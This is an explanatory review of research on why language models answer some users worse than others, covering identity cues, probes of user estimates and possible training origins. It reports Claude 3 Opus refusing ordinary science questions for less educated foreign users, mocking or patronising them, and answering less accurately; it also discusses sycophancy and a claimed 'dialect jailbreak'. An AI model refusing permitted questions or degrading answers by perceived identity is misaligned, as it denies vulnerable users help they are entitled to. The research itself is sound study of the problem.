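# Why language models answer some users worse than others, and what reduces the gap

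## What it means for answer quality to depend on the user

A large language model is a program that generates text in response to an input. Its answer depends on everything in that input, which usually includes more than the question. A user may mention an age or a job, or write in a second language. Some applications also store a profile of the user and add it to each new conversation. Researchers have found that details like these can make an answer better or worse even when they have nothing to do with the question.

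The textbook answer to when ovulation usually occurs is about day 14 of a 28-day menstrual cycle, whoever asks. But a language model might answer a neuroscientist well and give a worse answer to a man who says he lives in a village and had little schooling. It might tell him the wrong day, or the right day without mentioning that the day varies. It might also refuse to answer, answer correctly but in words fit for a small child, or mock his English. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) records a case in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused this question for a villager with little schooling and suggested a subject closer to his interests. The same model answered correctly for the other users in the experiment.

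The *perceived user* is the person who seems, from the input, to be asking. An *identity cue* is any part of the input that suggests who that person is, whether the user states it ("I am a teenager") or implies it through spelling, register or choice of topic.

### Quality and presentation

Adapting an answer to the user sometimes helps. A user who says he is new to chemistry benefits from an explanation of what a mole is, but a chemist does not. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, therefore separate the core content of an answer (its facts, its safety-critical information and whatever else the task requires) from its presentation (tone and level of explanation), and would let the user's identity influence only the presentation. Similarly, the judging instructions in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) tell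 a judge comparing two answers never to count tone, warmth, length or level of detail as a difference.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. Where identity is irrelevant to a request, the advice should be the same, with the same depth, tone and assumptions about what the reader can manage. Answers are also marked down for unrequested remarks about the person's identity. The stricter standard seems better for this subject, because a shorter answer often has fewer facts, and a kind reply that leaves out the numbers is a loss to a reader who could have used them. But it needs to be qualified for education and expertise, which are some evidence of what a person knows, unlike the race and gender studied in the paper. A user who asks for a simple explanation should also get one.

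It is often hard to tell whether an answer has been suited to the user or is simply worse. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), an audit of six commercial models on advice about quitting smoking, found that every model named prescription medicines to teenage personas less often than to older ones, by 32 to 67 percentage points. Part of that gap is proper clinical caution with minors. Five of the six models also gave expert personas fewer facts than novice ones. The models may have skipped basics that experts already know, or they may have left out something useful, and counting facts is not enough to tell which.

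### Counterfactual pairs

To measure the effect of identity, researchers write two prompts that are identical except for the identity they express. This is a *counterfactual pair*, and each prompt is one arm of it. In the notation of Demir and colleagues, a template T combines the content of the request, C, with an identity, a or a′, which gives the arms x = T(C, a) and x′ = T(C, a′). Let H(Y) stand for the parts of an answer Y that matter: its conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. *Counterfactual invariance* then requires, for every possible value h,

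p(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ p(H(Y) = h | x′).

The condition is about probabilities because a model usually samples its answers at random, so the same prompt sent twice can get different answers. One pair of unequal answers is therefore weak evidence that quality depends on the user, and a fair test needs many pairs.

Invariance is the wrong goal for some requests. Demir and colleagues sort pairs into three classes:

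- *Invariant* requests should get the same answer in both arms. Their example is cooking instructions for a black or a white user.
- *Dependent* requests need different answers. A list of notable female filmmakers has to contain different people from a list of male ones.
- *Agnostic* requests allow either treatment. Advice before a blind date can take the person's gender into account or leave it out, and both answers are reasonable.

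The recipe example varies the user, whereas the filmmaker example varies the people the user is asking about. Demir and colleagues swap the identity of the person the prompt focuses on, who is often not the user. A question about which cancer screenings the user is due for would be a dependent request in which the user's own identity matters. Sorting requests involves judgment, and Demir and colleagues concede that the normative claims behind their labels are contestable.

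The measured effect of a user's race or gender also depends on the cue that signals it. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect, explicit statements and earlier dialogue as cues, across nine combinations of task and model. For race, the effect measured with dialect differed in direction from that of most cues in six of the nine combinations, and the effect measured with earlier dialogue did so in five. An audit that signals race only through names can therefore reach a different conclusion about the same model than one that uses dialect.

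### How developers make an assistant

The first stage of building an assistant produces a *base model*. Software splits a very large body of text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of this text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. Formally, it lowers the sum of −log p(next token | preceding text) over the whole body of text. This objective has no term for users or helpfulness. Given a question, a base model produces a likely continuation, which may be a correct answer, the kind of wrong answer found on a forum, or more questions. Which continuation is likely depends on the preceding text, including what it suggests about the writer and the intended reader.

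The later stages are called *post-training*, which usually begins with fine-tuning on example answers. People, or another model, write good replies to a set of prompts. Developers then train the model on these conversations with the same next-token procedure, commonly scoring only its predictions of the reply's tokens. After this, the model answers questions in the manner of the examples instead of merely continuing the text.

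People find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, so developers next collect comparisons. A rater sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. From many such choices developers fit a *reward model*, r(x, y), which gives a single number to answer y under prompt x. In the usual recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ is

σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

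When two answers have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to about 95%. Fitting the model means choosing scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. As Demir and colleagues point out, adding a constant to every score under one prompt would not change the fit, so scores under different prompts share no common scale.

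The last stage is *reinforcement learning*. The assistant writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Demir and colleagues provide a small example of the whole sequence. They fine-tuned a base model with four billion parameters on 10,000 prompts. They then ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, drawing 16 answers to each prompt and judging each answer against the average of its group. Commercial laboratories vary this process. They often replace the human raters with another model, and in mathematics or programming they can use software to check the answer directly.

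The standard training recipe never compares the answers that two different users get to the same question, so a gap in quality can appear at any stage without the training objective penalizing it.

### The main demonstration

Poole-Dayan and colleagues put a short invented biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 1,000 came from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The biographies varied education, command of English and country of origin. One described a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston, and another described Alexei, from a small village in Russia, who writes in broken English about fishing and old cars. As a control, the models also answered each question without a biography. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, and the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3, which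 has eight billion parameters. They marked each reply as correct, incorrect or refused, and counted a reply that chose none of the options as refused.

On TruthfulQA, all three models did significantly worse than the control for less educated users and for non-native English speakers, and the drop was largest for users who were both. Results on SciQ were less consistent, and GPT-4's drops for less educated users were too small to be significant. *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users*, from MIT News, reports significant drops across all three models and both datasets, which is more than the paper's text supports.

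To isolate education more cleanly, the researchers also wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and nearly the same wording, so that only the level of schooling differed. They did this once for an American and once for an Iranian. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and question set | No biography | US, high education | Iran, high education | US, low education | Iran, low education |
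|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |

The three models respond differently to a user biography. GPT-4's accuracy barely changes. Llama 3 loses 21 points on SciQ for the highly educated American, more than it loses for the less educated one, so any biography seems to lower its accuracy on that test, and the drop isn't evidence of discrimination against less educated users. Its TruthfulQA scores even rise. The evidence that answer quality depends on the user comes from Claude. Its SciQ accuracy is 94.8% for a highly educated Iranian but 69.3% for one who differs only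 in having less schooling. Both prompts contain a biography, so the extra text cannot explain the gap.

Country had less effect on its own. GPT-4 and Llama 3 performed essentially the same for highly educated users from the United States, Iran and China. Claude did worse for the Iranian users on both question sets, and on TruthfulQA it did better for the Chinese users than when it was given no biography.

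Refusals follow the same pattern. Claude refused 3.6% of questions in the control and 10.9% for foreign users with little education. The rate stayed close to the control for users with only one of these traits, at 3.0% for less educated Americans and 3.8% for highly educated foreigners. Neither GPT-4 nor Llama 3 refused these users more often than the control. Refusals count against accuracy, so some of Claude's lost accuracy comes from questions it declined to answer, including questions it answered for others. The researchers read the refusals by hand and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users.

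Part of the gap may come from the model answering in the character of the user's biography, which is a different fault from giving a worse answer to a user it has inferred to be ignorant. Some of the published replies suggest this. Asked about investing, Claude answered in broken English that "in my village" people do not worry about such things. Asked about the amniotic egg, it replied that it had never heard of one. For their own tests, Zhang and colleagues chose a wording that earlier work had found to avoid this confusion ("You are a helpful assistant. I am…").

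The study also used few biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the ones a language model wrote for them may be caricatures that exaggerate the results. The models are old, too. The paper appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, but the preprint dates from June 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models several times.

Effects are smaller in tests on newer models, though these tests used different identities and wording, so the sizes are not strictly comparable. Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, the TruthfulQA questions under 18 stated identities, and its accuracy varied by up to 3.8 points. They also trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a fact from a model's internal activations, to tell true answers from false ones. The best probes were right 86 to 87% of the time whatever the identity,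 which suggests that the knowledge was still in the model and that the identity cue affected whether it appeared in its answers. Some newer models are less steady. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge, the accuracy of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B differed from its own average by about 4.5 points per identity, compared with about 0.35 for Llama 3.3.

Few people introduce themselves with a biography, so it matters whether ordinary writing has a similar effect. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) tested this by placing real conversations between 1,396 people and chatbots before new questions on medicine, law, benefits, salaries and politically charged facts. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, answers differed significantly between black and white users, and between women and men, on more than half of the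 questions in some of these fields. The study measures whether answers are consistent between groups, not which group got better ones. For medicine and law, the researchers also chose the questions on which each model was least certain, which makes small influences easier to detect. Some users may also have stated their identity outright in the earlier conversation. The average differences were sometimes small, and the largest in recommended starting salary was a little over $400.

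### One gap, several possible origins

Poole-Dayan and colleagues offer two explanations for their findings. The training text may carry people's prejudice towards non-native speakers. Alternatively, the cause may be the raters' preferences. People who know little about a topic tend to prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, and a model trained on such preferences learns to give less accurate answers to people who seem uneducated. For the refusals, they suggest that post-training taught the model to withhold answers where it might misinform. The reward model may also give higher scores to answers tailored to the user, which would encourage sycophancy, the habit of favouring what the user seems to want or believe over what is accurate.

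These causes would all produce the same table of scores, but they call for different repairs. If the base model already writes worse answers for a reader like Alexei, better raters will do little to fix this unless they also compare his answer with the neuroscientist's. A developer might then do better to hide the biography from the model while it writes the answer, or to change how the model internally represents its reader. If the reward model favors the difference, the developer has to change the reward, because further reinforcement learning against the old one would keep reinforcing that difference. Poole-Dayan and colleagues did not compare any model before and after a stage of its training, so we can't tell from their results which of these repairs would have helped Alexei.

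## How a model estimates who is asking, and how the estimate reaches the answer

Alexei's biography can lower the quality of his answer only if it first leaves some trace of a villager with little schooling in the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes. The information about a user's traits in these activations is the *user estimate*. The estimate then has to influence the choice of answer, for example whether the model names day 14, names another day or refuses. Finally, the model turns that choice into text one token at a time, and even a correct answer can lack detail or sound condescending.

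A model has no separate component for each of these steps, and a cue can also affect the answer without passing through an estimate of the user. A conversation about budget travel might lower the salary a model recommends simply because small sums have already come up. Separating the steps is still useful because remedies act at different ones. Deleting the biography removes the cue, while editing the model's activations changes the estimate but leaves the cue in place.

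### Linear probes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has its own list of a few thousand numbers, its *activations*. To find out whether these contain information about a trait, researchers collect the activations h for many inputs whose trait they already know, and train a small classifier on them. For a trait with two values, a linear probe computes

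p(trait | h) = σ(w · h + b),

where w is a list of weights as long as h, b is a single number, and σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model. Training adjusts only w and b and leaves the language model as it was. If the probe then does well on new inputs, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the trait. For a trait with more than two groups, the probe computes one such sum per group and picks the largest.

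A probe's good score does not show that the model uses the trait. Activations contain a lot of information about the input, much of which may not affect the answer. The score may also reflect the user's wording rather than an inference about the user. For example, a gender probe could score well by detecting the word "football", which a program that only counts words could also do.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares each probe score with a floor, which is the score that simple features of the input already allow, and a ceiling, which is the best score that the full input allows. The useful quantity is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

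(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

If the ceiling is 0.9, a probe score of 0.6 recovers 63% of the gap between floor and ceiling when the floor is 0.1, but only 14% when the floor is 0.55. Garg applied this test to probes that Yida Chen and colleagues had trained in 2024 to read users' demographics, and found that wording alone predicted the traits about as well as the probes did. These probes are therefore weak evidence that models form estimates of their users. Models may still do so, since anything they infer about a user has to come from the text.

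### Stated traits and stereotyped topics

Chen and colleagues trained their probes on conversations written by a language model, in which users' traits came through mostly as stereotypes. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) separates what a user states from what a stereotype suggests, using 14,000 conversations built from templates. The user opens with a greeting, which in some conversations states a trait ("Hello, I'm a teenager"). The user then asks for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits over six rounds. Some conversations mention only neutral items, such as bread, while others include items associated with a particular group, such as miso soup for Asian users. The researchers tested three open models with seven to nine billion parameters: Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.1, and OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI.

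Probes for age, gender, race and socio-economic status were trained on the greetings alone, with an extra class for greetings that give no information. Every probe reached 100% accuracy, as expected, since the greeting names the trait. After six rounds on neutral topics, accuracy was still at least 91% for every trait in Llama and about 87% or more in Gemma, but in OLMo it fell to 67% for age and 44% for gender.

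Stereotyped topics shifted the probes' readings even when the user had not stated their group. The table shows how often the probes assigned the user to a group at the end of the conversation. It also shows how often answers named only that group when the researchers asked questions to which the trait is relevant, such as a request for a story about a festival from the user's culture. Each cell gives the percentage for neutral topics, then for stereotyped ones.

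| Group the topics suggest | Gemma, probe | Gemma, answers | Llama, probe | Llama, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 7.4 → 98.8 | 0.0 → 0.2 | 0.0 → 24.6 | 2.1 → 25.8 |
| Hispanic | 0.0 → 89.0 | 0.0 → 1.1 | 0.0 → 53.8 | 0.0 → 34.3 |
| Black | 28.1 → 87.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 13.2 | 7.4 → 16.0 |
| Female | 35.6 → 92.6 | 20.4 → 40.2 | 0.1 → 20.0 | 18.2 → 20.9 |

Gemma's race probes moved much further than Llama's, but its answers almost never named the race, while Llama's often did. A strong probe reading is therefore a poor predictor of how much the answers will change. Part of this mismatch may arise because the researchers searched for words that name a group. In a manual check of other conversations, they found that Gemma sometimes adapted its answer without naming one, for instance by setting an Asian user's story at the Lunar New Year. Users would have trouble discovering this by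 asking, since the models almost never named the stereotyped group when the simulated user asked "What is my race?" or a similar direct question.

Gemma's age probe also mistakenly classified practically every user as a child after conversations on neutral topics. A probe trained on one-line greetings doesn't seem to transfer well to longer conversations, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

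Stereotyped topics can shift the estimate even when users have stated their identity. When users introduced themselves to Gemma as black and then discussed stereotypically Hispanic interests, the probe classified them as Hispanic 74% of the time and as black 24% of the time. Llama's estimates of race shifted less, but its probe classified 39% of self-described women as men after stereotypically male topics. Stereotypically white interests had little effect in Gemma, where the probe still classified self-described Asian users as Asian 99% of the time.

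Some of these probes may detect the topic rather than a belief about the user, since a question about Hispanic food brings Hispanic culture into the conversation. There is stronger evidence that the model's estimate of the user changed for gender, because Gemma's answers changed too, with mentions of the wrong, stereotyped gender rising by 8 to 20 percentage points. None of these tests measured whether the answers got worse.

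### Real conversations

Estimates are much weaker when the conversations come from real people. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used more than 34,000 conversations with people who had reported their own traits. They asked Kimi K2.6, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to guess those traits from one conversation at a time. Kimi did better than always guessing the most common group on only two of the seven traits, gender and English proficiency. On education it scored 33, while that strategy would have scored 60. Linear probes on the smaller Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models usually beat simple guessing, but their scores were low, at best around 70 out of 100 when choosing between two equally common groups.

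The researchers then added Kearney and colleagues' advice questions to the end of these conversations. Kearney and colleagues had mostly recorded the direction of the differences between groups, while the new study measured their size. Where salary recommendations differed significantly, the groups furthest apart differed by $342 on average and $883 at most. In the other fields, the groups furthest apart got different answers to at most about two of every 50 questions. By contrast, salary recommendations could differ by $20,000 between two individual conversations.

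English proficiency was the easiest trait for both Kimi and the probes to infer, yet it was among the traits that changed the advice least. This doesn't contradict the results for Alexei, because these questions ask for advice and have no answer key, and a biography states traits far more plainly than an ordinary conversation does.

The topics users had discussed affected salary recommendations more than the group they belonged to. Gemma's recommendations for two users from the same group who had discussed the same topic differed by $1,483 on average, which is the ordinary variation between conversations. The average difference was $25 larger when the users came from different groups and $194 larger when they had discussed different topics. The models recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about job searches.

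However, topic is related to identity. Younger participants discussed job searches more often, which helps to explain why the models recommended slightly lower salaries to them. A model can therefore treat groups differently without estimating anyone's age. But topic is only part of the explanation. When the researchers added it to their statistical model, the influence of the demographic traits fell by about 15%.

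### From the estimate to the answer

To show that a model's estimate of the user affects its answer, researchers have to change the estimate while keeping the request the same. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) does this by compressing a model's beliefs about a user into a short vector, from which those beliefs can be reconstructed. Researchers can edit the vector and put it back into the model. When they changed the user's inferred intent, the model's refusals of the same harmful request changed.

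This is good evidence that a user estimate can determine whether a model answers at all. But intent is a special case, because a person's purpose is a legitimate reason to refuse a dangerous request, and developers train models to consider it. The experiment does not show whether an estimate of low education makes a model choose a wrong answer to a science question. *Reading Between the Prompts* provides the closest evidence for demographic traits. Adding the probe's weights to models' activations made them name a user's stated group more often, but the researchers did not score these answers for accuracy either.

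### Stated and implied cues

If all cues acted through one shared estimate, stating a trait and implying it should change the answers in similar ways, though perhaps by different amounts. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared six kinds of cue and found partial support for this. A group's average answers were strongly correlated across cues, and very explicit cues produced stronger bias than implied ones, but the gaps between groups varied with the cue.

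Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared two signals of a user's identity, a stated profile and dialect. They asked Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL to respond in one sentence to each of 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia articles on gender, race, religion and politics. In the stated condition, the user wrote "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", or the same with "White" or "Singaporean" in place of "Black". In the dialect condition, the researchers omitted the profile and rewrote the instruction in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, but left the sentence opening in standard English. The control was a plain instruction with no profile.

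They measured how often the model failed to complete the sentence, how closely its answer matched the meaning of the Wikipedia text, and how negatively it portrayed people compared with that text. The table gives results for the stated profiles relative to a user who says he is white, and results for the dialects relative to the control.

| Measure | States "Black" | States "Singaporean" | Writes in AAVE | Writes in Singlish |
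|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals (percentage points, Gemma only) | +7.5 | −1.8 | +0.6 | −3.5 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | −0.0084 | −0.0097 | −0.0033 | +0.0066 |
| Negative portrayal | −0.005 | −0.008 | +0.006 | +0.016 |

For Singaporean users, two of the three effects reversed between stated identity and dialect. Stating the nationality made answers less similar to the source and less negative, while writing in Singlish made them more similar and more negative. For black users, stating the identity increased refusals, but writing in dialect barely did, and the effect on negative portrayal reversed. An audit that used only profiles would have missed these differences.

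Haq and Saldías interpret the results as a "dialect jailbreak", in which dialect avoids triggering safety training that reacts to explicit identity words. Their own counts offer only limited support for this. Of the 1,743 responses they classified as refusals, 38 were outright refusals. The rest were evasions such as asking for the full prompt, which is a fairly natural reaction to half a sentence. Gemma gave 630 of these evasive replies to the user who said he was black, 116 to the AAVE user and 95 in the control. AAVE did slightly worse than plain English, so most of the apparent benefit of dialect comes from dropping the profile. The two other stated profiles together drew 848 evasions, so stating any profile seems to make evasion more likely. Only Singlish drew fewer evasions than the control, with 16, and its instruction told the model more directly to write an answer.

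The gap between users who say they are black and those who say they are white is more convincing, because their prompts differ by only one word. But the differences in similarity to Wikipedia are tiny, and that similarity is a rough measure of quality. Each dialect also had only one wording, so its apparent effect may come from that particular sentence rather than the dialect.

A user's stated identity can also change an answer whose facts stay much the same. One model, when asked about anarchism in Algeria, gave self-described black and white sales executives roughly the same facts, but added "Good luck with your sales work" only for the black executive. This is a single example, but a test that scores only multiple-choice answers would not detect such a difference.

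An implied cue like dialect also makes the conversation informal, and a model that matches that register may become blunter without estimating the user's race. Alexei's biography stated his background and also described his broken English, so we can't tell from his results which kind of cue mattered.

### Knowledge and expression

An identity cue could lower accuracy by disturbing the model's internal representation of the facts, making true and false answers harder to tell apart. Or it could leave that representation intact and change only which answer the model gives. Zhang and colleagues' test of Llama 3.3 bears on this question because the model's accuracy varied with the user's stated identity, but the probes' accuracy barely did. The test used 790 TruthfulQA questions, each with one correct option and one plausible wrong one.

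The researchers probed the activations of *attention heads*, the parts of each layer that carry information from one token to another, and averaged the accuracy of the ten best heads. They compared stability using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across identities divided by the mean.

| Measure | Level | Coefficient of variation across 18 identities |
|---|---|---|
| Probes telling true answers from false | 86–87% correct | 0.33% |
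| The model's own answers | differ by up to 3.8 points | 1.12% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that identity cues affect only which answer the model expresses. If so, developers can help the users it serves badly without teaching it more facts. They can change the cues, the model's estimate of who is asking, or how the model chooses its answer. Zhang and colleagues, for example, remove irrelevant identity details before the model answers.

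The two measures differ less than they first appear to. The model answered about 80% of the questions correctly when no identity was given, so the coefficients correspond to standard deviations of roughly 0.9 percentage points for the answers and 0.3 for the probes. The largest gap, 3.8 points, is about 30 questions out of 790. Averaging over ten heads also removes some variation from the probe results but not from the model's answers.

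The probes were also trained on labelled examples of true and false answers. Their success shows that a trained classifier can recover the truth from the activations, but the later layers that produce the answer may not be able to. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether they used one probe for all identities or trained a new one for each. Success with a single probe would show that the facts keep the same internal form whoever asks, while success with separate probes would show only that the facts are recoverable for each identity.

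Other work gives the conclusion mixed support. Garg found that truth probes that transfer between datasets do better against simple text features than user-trait probes do, so a model's representation of truth can reflect more than wording. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) replayed role-play and jailbreak conversations to a Gemma model. The model's representation of truth stayed roughly stable for general questions but inverted for questions about the conversation's subject, so that true answers registered as false. Zhang and colleagues found stability on TruthfulQA, which consists of general questions, so their result may not extend to questions tied to the user's situation, or to a model that has taken on the role of the person in the biography.

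Their evidence also comes from one model with small gaps, and from users who state who they are. The largest known gap is in Claude 3 Opus, which scored 25 points lower on science questions when an Iranian user had less schooling. Anthropic has not released that model's weights, so outside researchers cannot read its activations or use this method to study the gap.

The distinction hardly matters for some remedies. Removing the biography would restore Alexei's answer even if the biography had disrupted the model's representation of the facts, because the disruption lasts only while the model processes that prompt. The success of this remedy therefore doesn't confirm that the knowledge was intact. The distinction matters more for reinforcement learning with the biography still in place, which can only reward answers the model already produces some of the time. If the biography has made the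 correct answer very rare, training will seldom reward it.

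## Text written for particular readers as a source

People usually write with a reader in mind. A doctor would explain ovulation differently in a medical journal than in a leaflet for teenagers. If people also tend to give worse answers to readers like Alexei, a model trained to predict their text could learn to do the same. The gap in quality would then begin in *pretraining*, the next-token training that produces a base model.

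This pretraining hypothesis has four premises:

1. Authors fit the content of what they write to their readers, as well as its style.
2. The text contains signs of who those readers are.
3. A model that learns to predict the next token also learns how these signs relate to the quality of what follows.
4. Post-training leaves that relation in place.

### How people adapt to their listeners

The best support for the first premise comes from sociolinguistics, the study of how language varies between people and situations. In *Language style as audience design*, Bell (1984) argued that a person's speech varies between occasions mainly because of who is listening. Speakers adapt most to the person they are addressing and less to others who are present. Bell's example is a Hawaiian Creole speaker whose grammar moved towards standard English by an average of 62% when he addressed an outside researcher,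 and by 29% when the researcher only sat in while he talked with friends.

Bell's evidence came from two New Zealand radio stations that shared studios and newscasters. He counted how often four of them softened a *t* between vowels, so that "writer" sounds like "rider". All four did this more on the station with the lower-status audience. The speakers, studios and mix of topics were the same on both stations, so he attributed the difference to the audience.

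These results show that people adapt their style, but not that they adapt the facts, since the newscasters could read the same news on both stations. In his later textbook, *The Guidebook to Sociolinguistics*, Bell lists objections to his model, including that he identified the audience as the cause only by ruling out other causes and that he underplayed the speaker's own role. He accepts some of the criticisms.

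Research on a related theory is slightly more relevant to quality. Giles and Smith found in 1979 that listeners may find speakers who adapt too much patronising. Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged many of Claude's refusals to less educated users patronising too.

The hypothesis could hold even if nobody tailored facts to readers. Beginners' forums may attract less careful contributors, and a model would learn the same association between beginners and wrong answers. But beginners also ask easier questions, so a model could instead learn to associate them with correct answers. Bell's evidence doesn't show which is true of the text that models learn from.

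### Signs of the reader

*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) describes Field and Tsvetkov's study of social media comments. Words about appearance and sex were so common in comments addressed to female public figures that they revealed the addressee's gender. Gender was harder to identify from comments addressed to female politicians, but a model trained on comments to politicians still detected microaggressions better than chance in text with no overt indication of gender.

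These were remarks to well-known people, whereas the hypothesis concerns answers to questions. Evidence about the reader is probably clearer in a question-and-answer thread, because the reader wrote the question and it comes just before the answer. Chatbot conversations have the same layout. Encyclopedia articles and most books contain much weaker evidence of who would read them.

### How a cue could lower accuracy

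An invented example shows how the first three premises would combine. Suppose a model has learned from two kinds of forum thread. Answers in beginner threads are right 70% of the time, and answers in expert threads are right 90% of the time. Given a new question, the model mixes the two according to the probability it assigns to each:

p(right | prompt) = p(beginner | prompt) × 0.7 + p(expert | prompt) × 0.9.

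If a model is right 70% of the time in beginner threads and 90% of the time in expert threads, and it gives "beginner thread" a probability of 0.2, its expected accuracy is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.86. If the user then adds a sentence in broken English that raises this probability to 0.8, expected accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.74. The model has lost no knowledge, since it would still be right 90% of the time in a thread that was clearly for experts.

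The loss equals the change in probability times the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of thread. In this example the loss is 0.6 × 20 = 12 points, and it could not exceed 20. A cue causes no loss if beginner threads are as accurate as expert ones.

The example also assumes that the model samples answers in proportion to their probability. Developers can instead set a model to always give its most likely answer. The cue would then matter only for questions where it makes a wrong answer the most likely one.

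### Models as simulators of writers

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) explains why next-token training could teach a model about people. Documents on the internet contradict one another, but a single document usually has one author, whose beliefs are fairly consistent. A model that infers what kind of author wrote the beginning of a document can better predict the rest. In Andreas's notation, an author with beliefs B and desires D forms an intention I, which produces an utterance U. The model is trained only on U, but representing B, D and I can help it predict U.

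Andreas demonstrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both sets, even where the two contradicted each other. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without labeling who wrote what. A linear probe of the network's activations partway through an article identified the type of author 98% of the time. When he set the network's starting state to the average for the first type of author, 89% of its output matched that type.

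Larger models behave similarly on TruthfulQA. Andreas reports that models gave truthful answers about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 58% of the time when the prompt contained truthful examples and attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% of the time when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the test questions, so the difference came from how the models used what they had already learned.

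This is good evidence that models infer a writer and continue the text as that writer would, at least for the models of 2022 and earlier. But the pretraining hypothesis is about readers. Including them would mean making the author's intention depend on a reader R as well, which changes p(I | B, D) to p(I | B, D, R). This extension is small in theory, because Andreas's claim already includes other people mentioned in a text, but his experiments do not test it.

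The theory does explain why Claude sometimes answered as if it were the person described in the user's biography. A model that distinguishes the user from the assistant would avoid this error, but it could still write a worse answer for Alexei.

The fourth premise concerns post-training, which pushes a model towards one writer, a helpful assistant, somewhat as the Professor Smith prompt did. That may not remove the reader's influence, because the same assistant can write differently for different people. Training on good answers to users like Alexei might remove it. Biographies affected Claude far more than GPT-4, though both had been through post-training. Only a comparison with their base models could show whether post-training had removed the reader's influence from GPT-4 or added it to Claude.

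### Flawed code in the prompt

Early research on programming suggested that the quality of a prompt affects the quality of a model's output. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, OpenAI's first model for writing software. The researchers gave it 158 programming problems, each preceded by three other problems with solutions. In one version the solutions were correct, and in the other they had subtle bugs. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling it to write correct code even if the previous code had bugs helped only a little.

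The researchers concluded that Codex could write better code than it did. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) attributes this to unwanted imitation. In the training data, buggy code tends to be followed by more buggy code, so a model that continues buggy code with more bugs is predicting well. Larger models wrote more correct code overall, but they were also better at matching the flaws.

Buggy code might instead confuse a model. The Codex researchers thought this unlikely to be a large factor, because its training code contained plenty of ordinary mistakes. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) found a much bigger drop in other models. On one set of problems, the share they solved at the first attempt fell from 41–55% to 0.5–3% when the code they had to complete contained a potential bug. Its researchers suspect that the models overlook the bug or cannot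 work around it. In their test, the bug was in the function the model had to finish. The bugs in the Codex test were in other problems, so Codex had nothing to work around, which makes its drop better evidence of imitation.

### Three explanations for a worse answer

If a user writes badly and gets a poor answer, the model may have copied the user's style, matched the quality of the surrounding text, or inferred a reader and written for that person. The Codex result is an example of matching quality, which a model can do without inferring a reader. The explanations predict different results when researchers change only the writing or only the stated identity.

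| Explanation | Worse writing, same stated identity | Same writing, different stated identity |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the user's style | The style of the answer changes but its facts do not | No change |
| Matching the quality of the text | A worse answer | No change |
| Inferring a reader | A worse answer, if the writing suggests a less educated reader | A worse answer for some identities |

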